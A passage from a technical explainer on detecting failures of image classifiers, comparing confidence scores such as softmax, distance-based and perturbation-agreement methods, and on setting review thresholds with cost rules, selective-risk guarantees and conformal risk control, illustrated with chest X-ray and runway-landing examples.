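4. Accept a new case only if its features fall inside one of the boxes for the predicted class.

Checking whether an input falls inside a box takes at most two comparisons per feature, so it is fast. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (2022) also requires each side of a box to lie close to some training image. But even a tight box can contain large regions without training images. For example, if two features always rise and fall together, the box still includes cases where one is high and the other is low.

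Measuring distance is a natural way to find unfamiliar inputs, but it misses images that look typical of the wrong class and raises false alarms on unusual images that the model classifies correctly.

### A second network that predicts errors

ConfidNet, the second network introduced earlier, learns to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to an image's true class. It is trained on images whose true class is known. For the first X-ray in the table, the classifier gave 0.786 to normal and 0.175 to pneumonia, so the training target is 0.786 if the X-ray is normal and 0.175 if it shows pneumonia. In use, the true class is unknown, so ConfidNet's estimate serves as the confidence score.

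The detector that Zimmermann and colleagues built to find missed people also learns from labelled failures. Running such a network usually takes little compute, but training it requires enough failures, and a classifier that gets almost all its training images right provides very few. Failures in use may also look different from those in training. Zimmermann and colleagues measured a much smaller benefit on unfamiliar kinds of image.

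### Agreement under small changes

Another approach is to alter the input slightly and see whether the answer changes. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) made six copies of each image: one rotated 2 degrees, one brighter, one with higher contrast, one with faint noise, one blurred and one compressed.

Their confidence score is the average of two numbers. The first is the share of copies for which the model gives the original answer. The second is 1 minus the average change in the highest softmax number. If five of the six copies keep the answer and the softmax number changes by 0.10 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.90) / 2, or 0.867. The model has to run seven times per image, and the process took 8 to 15 times as long as a single run.

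A model can give the same wrong answer on every copy of an input. One network in the study recognized drusen (small deposits under the retina) in only 12% of the retinal scans that showed them, and its wrong answers on those scans were as stable across copies as its answers on other scans.

### Rules on operating conditions

Engineers can also specify the conditions in which the system is allowed to work, called its *operational design domain*. In the landing system that Dario and colleagues studied, a monitor could check the aircraft's position, its speed and the weather, or image properties such as brightness. An X-ray system designed for adults could refuse images of children.

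Detectors can also apply rules to a system's output. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes monitors that raise an alarm when an object detector reports an object whose size or position is not on a list of expected values.

Such rules are easy to explain and usually take little computation, although some need extra sensors. They are hard to write for images, since developers often use machine learning because nobody can specify the task completely. They also miss every failure that occurs under conditions the rules permit. If all 500 failures in the worked example were on clear X-rays of adults, a rule about age and image quality would catch none of them.

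Dario and colleagues propose combining three kinds of monitor. The first uses rules to reject inputs from outside the permitted conditions. The second rejects inputs that meet those conditions but differ from the training data. The third checks the model itself for abnormal behaviour, because the model can fail even on familiar inputs.

### The FD-Shifts benchmark

Researchers had developed many of these scores for different purposes and tested them in different ways. Jaeger and colleagues built FD-Shifts to compare them on the same task, detecting wrong outputs whatever their cause. They used six image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, wildlife camera pictures, photographs in 13 broad categories, and microscope images of tissue that may contain cancer.

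The tests covered the five sources of failure in the earlier checklist, although not every collection included all five. Jaeger and colleagues used convolutional networks, the long-established design for images, and vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches. They compared the softmax baseline with entropy, Monte Carlo dropout, ConfidNet, distance-based scores and several other methods, mainly by AURC.

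No score beat the softmax baseline across all these sources of failure. The baseline was best or close to best except on unseen classes, where distance-based scores sometimes did better, though the advantage could be small. In the earlier comparison on small photographs, the distance score was slightly better on similar-looking unseen classes, but its AURC on unseen subtypes was more than twice the baseline's.

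#### Rounding errors in the baseline

The rounding problem described earlier can make the softmax baseline look worse than it is in a comparison. The standard 32-bit format cannot store any number between about 0.99999994 and 1. If the raw score of the winning class is more than about 17 above the others, its softmax score rounds to exactly 1, so cases with leads of 18 and 30 get the same softmax score. This rounding starts at a lead of about 37 with 64-bit numbers and about 8 with 16-bit numbers.

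Rounding affects very accurate networks most because they often have large leads. The network in the earlier example was a vision transformer tested on CIFAR-10, and switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised its failure AUROC by 0.09. Few newer methods improve on the baseline by nearly that much, so a new score could look like a breakthrough just because it avoids the rounding.

Developers can prevent the problem by calculating the softmax with 64-bit numbers. They can also add up the probabilities of every class except the predicted one and flag cases where the sum is high. This gives the same ranking, and computers store very small numbers much more precisely than numbers just below 1.

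### Adding distance to the softmax score

A distance score that performs worse than the baseline on its own might still help if it catches failures the baseline misses. Shin and Kim tested this idea with CANARY, published in October 2026. They point out that the softmax score reduces hundreds of features to one number. In a network with 768 features, a small change to the features barely affects that number unless part of the change is in one particular direction. The other 767 directions might contain information about failures.

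CANARY needs no further training of the network. It works as follows:

1. Take the features of correctly classified training images and find the 512 directions in which they vary most. Remove these directions, because they mostly separate the classes, which the softmax score already reflects. A network with 768 features has 256 directions left.
2. In the remaining directions, measure the distance from the new image to the 100th-closest correctly classified training image of the predicted class.
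3. Compare this distance with the distances for correctly classified validation images, which were not used for training. A result of 0.02 means that only 2% of them were farther away. Convert the softmax score in the same way, so that a low number again means an unusual case.
4. Combine the two results, where w is the weight of the softmax score:

CANARY score = w × ln(softmax result) + (1 − w) × ln(distance result)

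Suppose w is 0.9. An image with a softmax result of 0.60 and a distance result of 0.02 scores −0.85. An image with 0.50 for both results scores −0.69. The second image ranks higher despite its lower softmax result, because the first is so unlike other images of its predicted class.

Shin and Kim tested five main networks on ImageNet photographs. The table gives the failure AUROC for three of them, averaged over 77 sets of corrupted or unusual images.

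| Confidence score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| DOCTOR | 0.851 | 0.852 | 0.829 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

CANARY beat the baseline on all three, but only by 0.001 to 0.009. It helped most where the softmax score was weakest. It also helped more on naturally unusual images, such as drawings of the objects, than on artificially corrupted ones. The Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on one network and fairly well on another, so a good result on one network is weak evidence that a method will work on a different one.

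CANARY matched or beat the baseline in 382 of 385 tests, which shows that it rarely makes results worse, but the tests overlap heavily. For each network, 75 of the 77 test sets are the same photographs with different corruptions. On CIFAR-100, CANARY matched or beat the baseline in 136 of 150 tests, with negligible losses in the rest, but another distance-based score had a better average.

CANARY adds only about 50 millionths of a second of computing per image on a consumer graphics card. Its stored training features take up about 0.6 gigabytes for ViT-B/16. It still misses confident failures that look typical of the wrong class. Shin and Kim leave medical images to future work.

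*ShiftGuard*, from November 2026, shows that adding distance can also make a detector worse. It measured the distance to the average features of the predicted class in a network trained on CIFAR-10:

| Confidence score | Failure AUROC | Failures among the 5,000 most confident outputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Softmax | 0.923 | 8 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 48 |
| Softmax and entropy | 0.924 | 8 |
| Softmax, entropy and distance | 0.881 | 34 |

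Combining softmax and entropy produced no statistically significant improvement. Adding distance left four times as many failures in the most confident half of the outputs, the half a cautious system would accept.

The two methods combine their scores differently, which may explain why one helped and the other did harm. CANARY first removes much of the information that softmax already contains, then chooses the weight that ranks failures best on validation images. The best weight for softmax was between 0.70 and 0.95. *ShiftGuard* fitted a formula to estimate the probability of an error rather than to rank failures, and had only 76 errors to fit it on. It also used a simpler distance. Its result comes from one training run without distribution shift, so it does not rule out better combinations.

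### Whether stable answers are more often correct

Kalita and Singh compared their agreement score with the softmax baseline on unaltered test images, which included everyday photographs and retinal scans. The baseline had the higher average failure AUROC in every group of models:

| Models | Softmax | Agreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Convolutional networks with a new final layer | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Vision transformers with a new final layer | 0.891 | 0.855 |
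| Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen network designs, tested on CIFAR-10 | 0.865 | 0.778 |

The reason lies in what it takes to change an answer. The first X-ray has raw scores of 2.0 for normal, 0.5 for pneumonia and −1.0 for other, so "normal" leads by 1.5. A small alteration changes the answer only if another class catches up. Kalita and Singh prove that this requires

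lead ≤ √2 × size of the change in the raw scores

where the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For this X-ray, the size must be at least 1.5 / √2, or 1.06. Lowering "normal" by 0.75 and raising "pneumonia" by 0.75 is just enough.

The softmax score already largely reflects the lead, so agreement can add information only if the raw scores of failures move more than those of correct outputs with the same lead. When Kalita and Singh compared outputs with similar leads, the size of the movement separated failures from correct outputs with an AUROC of only 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

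Agreement did help when noise in the image had made the model overconfident. On four kinds of noise, its failure AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the lead's. Blurring alone worked best, with 0.878 against 0.753, because blurring removes some of the noise and so shows whether the answer depended on it.

This advantage was hard to use without knowing the type of corruption in advance. A detector that learned to combine confidence and agreement gained 0.067 AUROC on a new kind of noise when its training examples included other kinds of noise, but only 0.002 when they included none. In the same kind of test on blurred images, adding agreement lowered AUROC by 0.046.

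The agreement score was also much better than softmax at detecting images that an attacker had altered to cause mistakes. For the weakest attack, its AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.37 for softmax. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to make the wrong answer stable. In a further test, attacks of this kind defeated the detector, but only 6% to 9% of them still changed the model's answer.

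Averaging the predictions from the extra runs can be more useful than counting disagreements. On 14 networks trained only on CIFAR-10, averaging over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image raised the failure AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939. On the 13 network designs, it only matched the baseline AUROC of 0.865.

### Saliency maps at a new hospital

A *saliency map* colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the model's answer. Developers often show one next to a medical finding, in the hope that a doctor will notice if the model relied on the wrong area. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the maps could also detect errors automatically. They calculated how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

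concentration = share of the map inside the chest area / share of the image that the chest area covers

If 90% of the map lies in a chest area that covers 60% of the image, the concentration is 1.5. The baseline was the distance between the model's score and its decision threshold. The table shows the failure AUROC for findings that the convolutional network called positive.

| Site | Baseline | Map concentration |
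|---|---:|---:|
| NIH, where the model was trained | 0.646 | 0.484 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 |

Map concentration was close to chance at two of the three sites and worse than the baseline at all three. Chapagai and colleagues then added it to a detector that combined the baseline with a measure of how well the model's outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image agreed. Their confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any site.

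At Hanoi, the addition lowered the convolutional network's failure AUROC by 0.023. At the NIH, wrong findings had slightly more concentrated maps than correct ones after adjusting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error, but this relation was reversed at Hanoi. Refitting the detector with local labels did not improve it for positive findings, though it did help detect some missed findings, with gains of 0.024 to 0.052.

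A map that highlights the chest is weak evidence that a finding is correct, because the features that mislead the model are usually in the chest too. The study did not include doctors, so it does not show how the maps would affect their decisions.

### Why detectors fall short of a perfect ranking

A perfect ranking would give every correct output a higher confidence score than every failure. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) study the gap between this ideal and real detectors in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* Detector A accepts 90% of cases, and 98.9% of those are correct. The model is right on 95% of all cases, so with a perfect ranking, all of the accepted 90% could be correct. The gap is therefore 1.1 percentage points.

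Rabanser and Papernot divide the gap into five components:

| Component | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A shadow on an X-ray fits two diagnoses | Repeated labels, though some ambiguity will remain |
| Limits of the model | The network is too simple to learn the difference between two diseases | A more capable network |
| Ranking error | A wrong reading has a higher score than a correct one | An ensemble, or a score that uses the features |
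| Sampling error | The test contains few failures | More labelled cases |
| Training problems and distribution shift | The hospital replaces its scanner | Better training, or adaptation to the new data |

They tested most of these in separate experiments. On artificial data made of two interlocking crescents of points, the gap grew when they added noise and shrank when they replaced a simple model with a small neural network. On CIFAR photographs, accuracy among accepted outputs was lower for images that human labellers disagreed about more. The gap also widened as they corrupted images more severely, and distribution shift contributed to it on tissue images from another hospital.

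Researchers compared several confidence scores on CIFAR-100 to examine ranking error. Temperature scaling made the models better calibrated but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most. This fits the theory, since temperature scaling changes the order of cases only slightly, while an ensemble can change it substantially.

However, the experiments summarize the gap with excess AURC, which also depends on accuracy. Some of the benefit of ensembles and more capable networks may therefore come from making fewer mistakes rather than ranking them better. Bernhardt and colleagues measured ranking separately and found no consistent benefit from ensembles of three networks on medical images.

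The five components are more useful as a checklist than as a sum. Rabanser and Papernot present the sum as an upper limit on the gap, but that limit does not hold under their stated formula for the component that measures the model's limits. For classes 0 and 1, the formula compares the probability that the model is right with the probability that the true class is 1. These are identical whenever the model predicts 1, so the component is zero even if the prediction is poor.

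Suppose every case has a 30% chance of belonging to class 1, and the model always answers 1. At 30% coverage, a perfect ranking would accept only correct outputs, but 30% of the outputs the real system accepts are correct, a gap of 70 percentage points. In a very large test without distribution shift, the components add up to only 30 points, all from ambiguity. This doesn't affect the experiments, because they measure the gap directly.

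### Choosing candidates

A tester should start with the softmax score, calculated precisely enough to avoid rounding errors. None of the alternatives has beaten it consistently across tasks, and CANARY, which comes closest on photographs, improves on it only slightly. A detector that needs more resources should clearly outperform this baseline on the same model and the same failures.

The other candidates depend on which failures the tester expects:

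- For unseen classes, include a distance-based score, and check that it does not miss more ordinary failures.
- For known types of noise, try comparing the answers before and after a slight blur.
- If there is time to run the model more than once, try averaging over altered copies or several networks.
- If the features are available, try a combination such as CANARY, and choose its settings on separate data.
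- If engineers can define the permitted conditions, add rules to enforce them alongside any of these scores.

*OpenMIBOOD* tested 24 detectors of unfamiliar inputs on 14 medical datasets and found that conclusions from everyday photographs did not carry over to medical data. Kalita and Singh cite a 2026 benchmark of medical images under distribution shift by Steinmetz and colleagues, in which no single score was best throughout. The benchmark's code is public in a toolkit called *FailCatcher*, so a hospital can run several of the methods on its own classifier.

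## Setting the threshold and weighing the costs

AURC and AUGRC average over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. Choosing that threshold means deciding how many reviews are worth doing to avoid one silent failure. Developers can assign a cost to each review and each silent failure, or start from a tolerable error rate.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a review costs r and a silent failure costs s, and reviewers correct every failure they see, which is optimistic. If an output has probability p of being wrong, accepting it costs p × s on average and flagging it costs r. Flagging is cheaper when p × s is greater than r, which gives Chow's rule:

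flag if p > r / s

If a review costs 1 and a silent failure costs 50, the hospital should flag every X-ray with more than a 2% chance of being misread. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the same rule in terms of confidence. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the system should reject a case when the probability of its top class is at most 1 − c. Here c is 1/50, or 0.02, so the system accepts a reading only when its top class has a probability above 0.98.

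The cost of an error can differ between cases. If wrongly reporting pneumonia cost 5 instead of 50, the hospital would still flag a "normal" reading at a 2% chance of error, but a "pneumonia" reading only at 20%.

The table applies the original prices, 1 and 50, to the 10,000 X-rays in the worked example.

| | Reviews | Silent failures | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No detector | 0 | 500 | 25,000 |
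| Detector B | 1,000 | 400 | 21,000 |
| Review of every X-ray | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Detector A | 1,000 | 100 | 6,000 |

Detector B costs less than no detector, but more than twice as much as having a radiologist read everything. Detector A costs the least as long as a silent failure costs between 2.5 and 90 times as much as a review, so a hospital that is unsure about the figure of 50 can still choose A with some confidence. Detector B beats both no detector and full review only if a silent failure costs between 10 and 22.5 times as much as a review.

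#### Finding the threshold without exact probabilities

Chow's rule uses the true probability of error, which a softmax score may estimate badly. Among readings with a score of 0.98, 10% might be wrong instead of 2%. However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule only requires knowing whether each case's probability of error is above or below the limit, not its exact value.

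Developers can find that limit by counting failures in labelled cases. Suppose raising detector A's threshold flags another 1,000 X-rays, and 40 of them are failures. The extra reviews cost 1,000 and prevent 2,000 in harm, so the total cost falls to 5,000. If the next 1,000 X-rays contain 10 failures, reviewing them costs 1,000 and prevents only 500 in harm. The hospital should keep raising the threshold until the share of failures among the newly flagged cases drops to 2%.

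Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), shows that the error rate can be estimated even without labels if the probabilities are correct. If raising the limit on p from 2% to 3% adds 400 accepted cases, about 10 of them should be wrong, because each has between a 2% and 3% chance of error. If the probabilities are miscalibrated, the estimate can be badly wrong.

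#### When nobody can agree on prices

Some harms are hard to quantify. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, and doubt that anyone could assign sensible costs to it.

One alternative is to fix the amount of review. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) also considered how to minimize errors at a given rejection rate. A hospital with time for 1,000 reviews would flag the 1,000 X-rays with the lowest confidence scores. This keeps the workload predictable but doesn't limit silent failures. If the model gets worse, the hospital still reviews 1,000 X-rays and more wrong reports go out. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead fix the selective risk, which is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, and let the amount of review vary.

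### Guarantees on selective risk

Choosing the threshold that just meets a target selective risk on labelled cases can leave the risk in use above the target. Jürgens and colleagues point out that this method ignores chance, since the labelled cases may happen to contain few failures.

A guarantee allows for this by using an upper bound on the risk instead of the measured value. If the detector accepts m labelled cases and k of them are failures, the bound b is the solution of

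Σ (m choose j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ, summed over j = 0 to k

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true risk is b. With δ = 0.05, a true risk above b would produce k or fewer failures less than 5% of the time. Detector A accepted 9,000 X-rays with 100 failures, so its measured risk is 1.1% and the bound b is 1.3%.

This calculation is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best is more likely to pick one that did well by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method searches for a threshold while correcting for the number of attempts:

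1. Collect labelled cases that played no part in training, and sort them by confidence score.
2. Use the middle score as the threshold, and count the accepted cases and the failures among them.
3. Calculate the upper bound on the risk, with δ divided by the number of thresholds the search will try.
4. If the bound is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
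5. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time. With 5,000 cases, this takes 13 attempts.

The method returns the last threshold and its bound. The developer still has to compare the bound with the target, because a poor confidence score can leave the bound far above the target.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method using the highest softmax output as the confidence score and setting δ to 0.001. They chose thresholds on half of the held-out images and measured the results on the other half.

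| Images | Target risk | Coverage | Measured risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 2% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |

The risk stayed below the target in every row, but the guarantee does not cover how many cases the system can accept. At a 2% target, the CIFAR-100 system sends almost four fifths of its images to the fallback. A manager told only that the error rate was guaranteed to be below 2% might not expect that workload.

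A weak point in the proof is that it corrects for the 13 thresholds the search tries, but the same labels determine which 13 those are. A stricter approach is to list all candidate thresholds before looking at the labels and correct for every one, as *ShiftGuard* does.

#### How many labelled cases a guarantee needs

*ShiftGuard* compared five confidence scores on a CIFAR-10 network that classified 92.9% of test images correctly. For each score, it fixed 21 candidate thresholds in advance and tested them on 250, 500 and 1,000 labelled images. That makes 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, so each bound used δ = 0.05 / 315, or about 0.00016. From the thresholds whose bound met the target, it picked the one that accepted the most labelled images.

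The table gives the share of 10,000 test images that the system accepted at the chosen threshold, with a 5% target. "None" means no threshold passed, so the system accepted no images.

| Confidence score | 250 labelled images | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | None | None | 62.0% |
| Softmax, entropy and distance | None | 67.7% | 80.6% |

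The arithmetic explains the failures at 250 images. If a threshold accepts m labelled images with no failures, the bound is 1 − 0.00016^(1/m), which doesn't fall to 5% until m = 171. At least 171 of the 250 images must therefore score above the threshold with no failures among them, or more if there is a failure. Distance ranked some failures too high to meet this requirement. A developer who commits to one threshold in advance needs only 59 accepted images without a failure, so a short list of candidate thresholds greatly reduces the labelling needed.

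For the entropy threshold chosen with 1,000 labelled images, the target risk was 5%, the upper bound was 4.0%, and the measured risk on the test images was 2.05%. Someone who took the target for a forecast would expect more than twice as many errors as the system made. The guarantee covers only the 4.0% bound, so treating 2.05% as the guaranteed level would be overconfident.

A target can also be too easy. *ShiftGuard* certified thresholds for a 10% target as well, but the network was wrong on only 7.1% of test images, so the network would have met that target without a detector.

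### Guarantees on average

*Conformal risk control* offers a weaker guarantee that usually allows more coverage. It gives each case a loss between 0 and 1 and chooses the least strict threshold for which

(total loss on the labelled cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of labelled cases and α is the target. The added 1 assumes the worst about the next case, the one whose outcome nobody knows yet.

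To control the silent failure rate, a hospital counts a loss of 1 for each silent failure and 0 for everything else. With 999 labelled X-rays and a target of 1%, the threshold must satisfy (silent failures + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 0.01. The hospital therefore picks the lowest threshold that leaves at most 9 silent failures.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out two main assumptions. The first is that the labelled cases and the next case are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent cases from one unchanging population satisfy this. The second is that the loss never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The silent failure rate meets this condition because flagging more cases cannot create a silent failure.

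The guarantee holds on average over both the next case and the choice of labelled cases. If many hospitals followed the recipe above, each with its own 999 X-rays, their silent failure rates would average at most 1%, but nearly half of the hospitals could be above 1%. The earlier method with δ = 0.05 would leave at most 5% of them above their target. A regulator approving a single system would probably want the earlier method's stronger guarantee.

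#### Why selective risk is harder to control

Selective risk can rise as the threshold becomes stricter, as it does when the most confident output is wrong. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method of that name, proves that the method's guarantee can fail by an arbitrary amount for losses that can rise in this way.

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, rewrites selective risk as a loss for each case. For a 10% target, an accepted failure counts as 1, an accepted correct output as 0 and any flagged output as 0.1. The selective risk is at most 10% when the average loss is at most 0.1. If raising the threshold causes a correct output to be flagged, that output's loss rises from 0 to 0.1, which breaks the second assumption.

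*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a known repair that replaces each loss with the highest value it would reach at the current threshold or any stricter one. This works in principle but is useless here, because every correct output would count as a loss of 0.1 even when accepted. The average loss could then never be below 0.1, and with the added 1 no threshold would pass.

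Angelopoulos instead measures how much the result changes when one labelled case is left out. If the choice of threshold is stable, a small safety margin is enough. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated margin was 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy on the accepted images was slightly below 90% without the margin and slightly above 90% with it. A method with a high-probability guarantee was much more cautious, and its results varied more. Angelopoulos estimates the margin by resampling the labelled cases, but has not proved that this estimate is always large enough.

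### What breaks when the data change

All these guarantees assume that the cases in use are like the labelled ones. If the hospital replaces its scanner, the certified risk stays at 1.3%, but the actual risk could be any value, and the calculation would not reveal the change.

In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) restore a guarantee by collecting a small labelled sample from the new population. They use part of it to train a second model that predicts where the old one fails, and the rest to set the threshold. Their guarantee covers sets of possible answers instead of single ones, but it also requires labels from the new setting.

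They also show that an average can mislead even when the population has not changed. If a model has memorized 90% of the cases it will receive and fails on every unfamiliar one, it still satisfies a 90% guarantee. Likewise, a model with a certified selective risk of 1.3% at a hospital could have a far higher risk among children if the hospital sees few of them.

#### Choosing a threshold for unknown threats

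Developers could try to prepare for change by including altered or unfamiliar images when they set the threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested whether this helps. They combined three image collections, two networks and four detectors, and exposed each combination to nine threats, such as blur, unseen classes and adversarial images. For each threat, they set the threshold on four different sets of images:

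- ordinary images only
- ordinary images and the threat to come
- ordinary images and the eight other threats
- ordinary images and all nine threats

They then tested every threshold on new ordinary images mixed with the threat. With two ways of choosing the best threshold, this gave 1,728 results.

Thresholds worked best when the developers had examples of the coming threat and no others. Adding the eight other threats was no substitute. Their scores were so varied that the best threshold for the mixture suited none of them well. When the threat is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend using ordinary images only and choosing the threshold with the highest *g-mean*:

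g-mean = √(detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate))

The study ranks the strategies, so it shows which one usually did better but not by how much. It still casts doubt on evaluations that tune a threshold on the same kind of threat they test, because developers can rarely do this for a deployed system.

The threshold also depends on the formula used to set it. Dang and colleagues first used F1, which combines precision and recall, but in 116 of 864 experiments this led to a threshold that flagged every output. Balancing the numbers of failures and correct outputs reduced this problem. Another common approach is to set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of correct outputs. This gave fewer false alarms than the g-mean but caught fewer failures, and the overall balance was worse.

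The g-mean does not include costs, however. Suppose a stricter threshold raised Detector A's detection rate to 90% and its false alarm rate to 20%. Its g-mean would worsen from 0.87 to 0.85, but at the hospital's prices the total cost would fall from 6,000 to 4,850. A hospital that knows its costs should use them, rather than the g-mean, to set the threshold.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

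Chow's rule puts safety and workload on one scale. Safety engineers often prefer to measure them separately, so that a large reduction in workload cannot hide a small increase in danger. Guerin and colleagues propose three measures that keep the two apart. Each case gets a safety score for how dangerous the outcome is and a mission score for how well the system does its job.

- *Safety gain* is the average safety score with the monitor minus the average without it.
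- *Residual hazard* is the average safety score with a perfect model minus the average with the real model and its monitor.
- *Availability cost* is the average mission score without the monitor minus the average with it.

In the simplest version, every silent failure is equally bad and every false alarm is equally inconvenient. Safety gain is then the share of all cases that are flagged failures, residual hazard is the silent failure rate, and availability cost is the share of all cases that are false alarms. For detector A, these are 4%, 1% and 6%. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, 5%.

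#### Unequal harms

The scores can also reflect how serious each failure is. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a car that reads road signs, where mistaking a 30 limit for a 20 limit is much less dangerous than mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit.

In the earlier example, detector A caught 380 of the 400 failures on healthy patients but only 20 of the 100 on ill patients. If a failure has a hazard of 1 on an ill patient and 0.1 on a healthy one, the detector removes 58 of a total hazard of 140, or 41%, although its detection rate is 80%.

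#### Harmful false alarms

Selective risk doesn't measure the harm from false alarms, because it ignores flagged cases. Guerin and colleagues studied a drone making an emergency landing in a city. A network looks for landing zones without roads or buildings, and a monitor checks each zone again at higher resolution. If the monitor rejects every zone, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, so rejecting a safe zone can land the drone on a road.

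Guerin and colleagues found that a drone's monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they counted only whether it rejected unsafe landing zones, but only about a third when they compared where the drone would land with and without the monitor. On some images, the monitor made landing less safe.

Under Chow's rule, deploying the parachute counts as a review with a very high penalty. The more dangerous the fallback, the more likely a failure has to be before flagging is worthwhile.

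### The runway monitors

Dario and colleagues applied the simple version of these measures to their runway detector. They used one monitor of each of the three kinds that they propose combining:

- The *position monitor* checks that the aircraft is within the permitted range of positions and angles for landing.
- The *image monitor* checks the image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and variety of pixel values against the training images.
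- The *internal-state monitor* applies box abstraction to numbers from inside the network.

An image passes only if every monitor in use accepts it. Dario and colleagues report the first three columns of figures as shares of all 2,212 test images. The other three columns are calculated from those.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Selective risk |
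|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal-state | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| Position and internal-state | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Each figure for the three monitors together would leave a decision-maker with a different impression:

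| Figure | Likely conclusion | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Residual hazard of 10.5%, down from 20.2% | The monitors halve the danger | They do it partly by rejecting 40.8% of images |
| Detection rate of 48% | The monitors miss half of the failures | How many correct outputs they reject |
| Availability cost of 31.1% | The system loses just under a third of its images | The further 9.7% that it rejects correctly and also cannot use |
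| Selective risk of 17.7%, down from 20.2% | An accepted image is hardly safer than before | The system accepts fewer images, so fewer failures get through |

The halved hazard is the most misleading figure, because most of the reduction comes from using the system less. The three monitors reject 40.8% of images and lower the residual hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%, but rejecting the same share at random would lower it to 12.0%.

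The image monitor flags 20% of failures and 19% of correct outputs, so it does little better than chance on these images. Adding it to the other two monitors lowers the residual hazard but slightly raises the selective risk. Dario and colleagues still take the nearly additive gains from the separate monitors as evidence that the monitors complement each other.

The internal-state monitor is the most selective. It catches about as many failures as the image monitor with fewer than half the false alarms, and its selective risk of 18.1% is close to that of all three monitors combined. However, it would rank last if the monitors were compared only on residual hazard.

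The position monitor rejects images from positions where the system was never meant to work. An operator may want to refuse those images even if the network happens to be right, and these figures do not reflect that benefit.

Assigning costs to errors and rejections can help to settle the choice. Suppose every rejected image costs 1, whether or not the network was right. If a wrongly accepted image costs less than about 5.3, using the internal-state monitor alone has a lower total cost than using all three monitors or rejecting every image. Using all three has the lowest cost of these options only between about 5.3 and 5.6, and rejecting every image has the lowest above that. A wrong runway position during a landing probably costs far more than 5.6, which would mean not using the system at all. Dario and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because they judge availability too low for safety-critical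 use. Both conclusions are based on individual images, but an aircraft receives a stream of them, and alarms can accumulate during an approach.

#### Corrupted images

Dario and colleagues also tested the image and internal-state monitors on corrupted copies of the test images, using five kinds of corruption, each at three severity levels. The rates in the table are derived from their results for five of the fifteen combinations.

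| Corruption | Images with errors | Image monitor: detection rate | Image monitor: false alarm rate | Internal-state monitor: detection rate | Internal-state monitor: false alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Light noise | 32% | 100% | 99.7% | 12% | 17% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
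| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |

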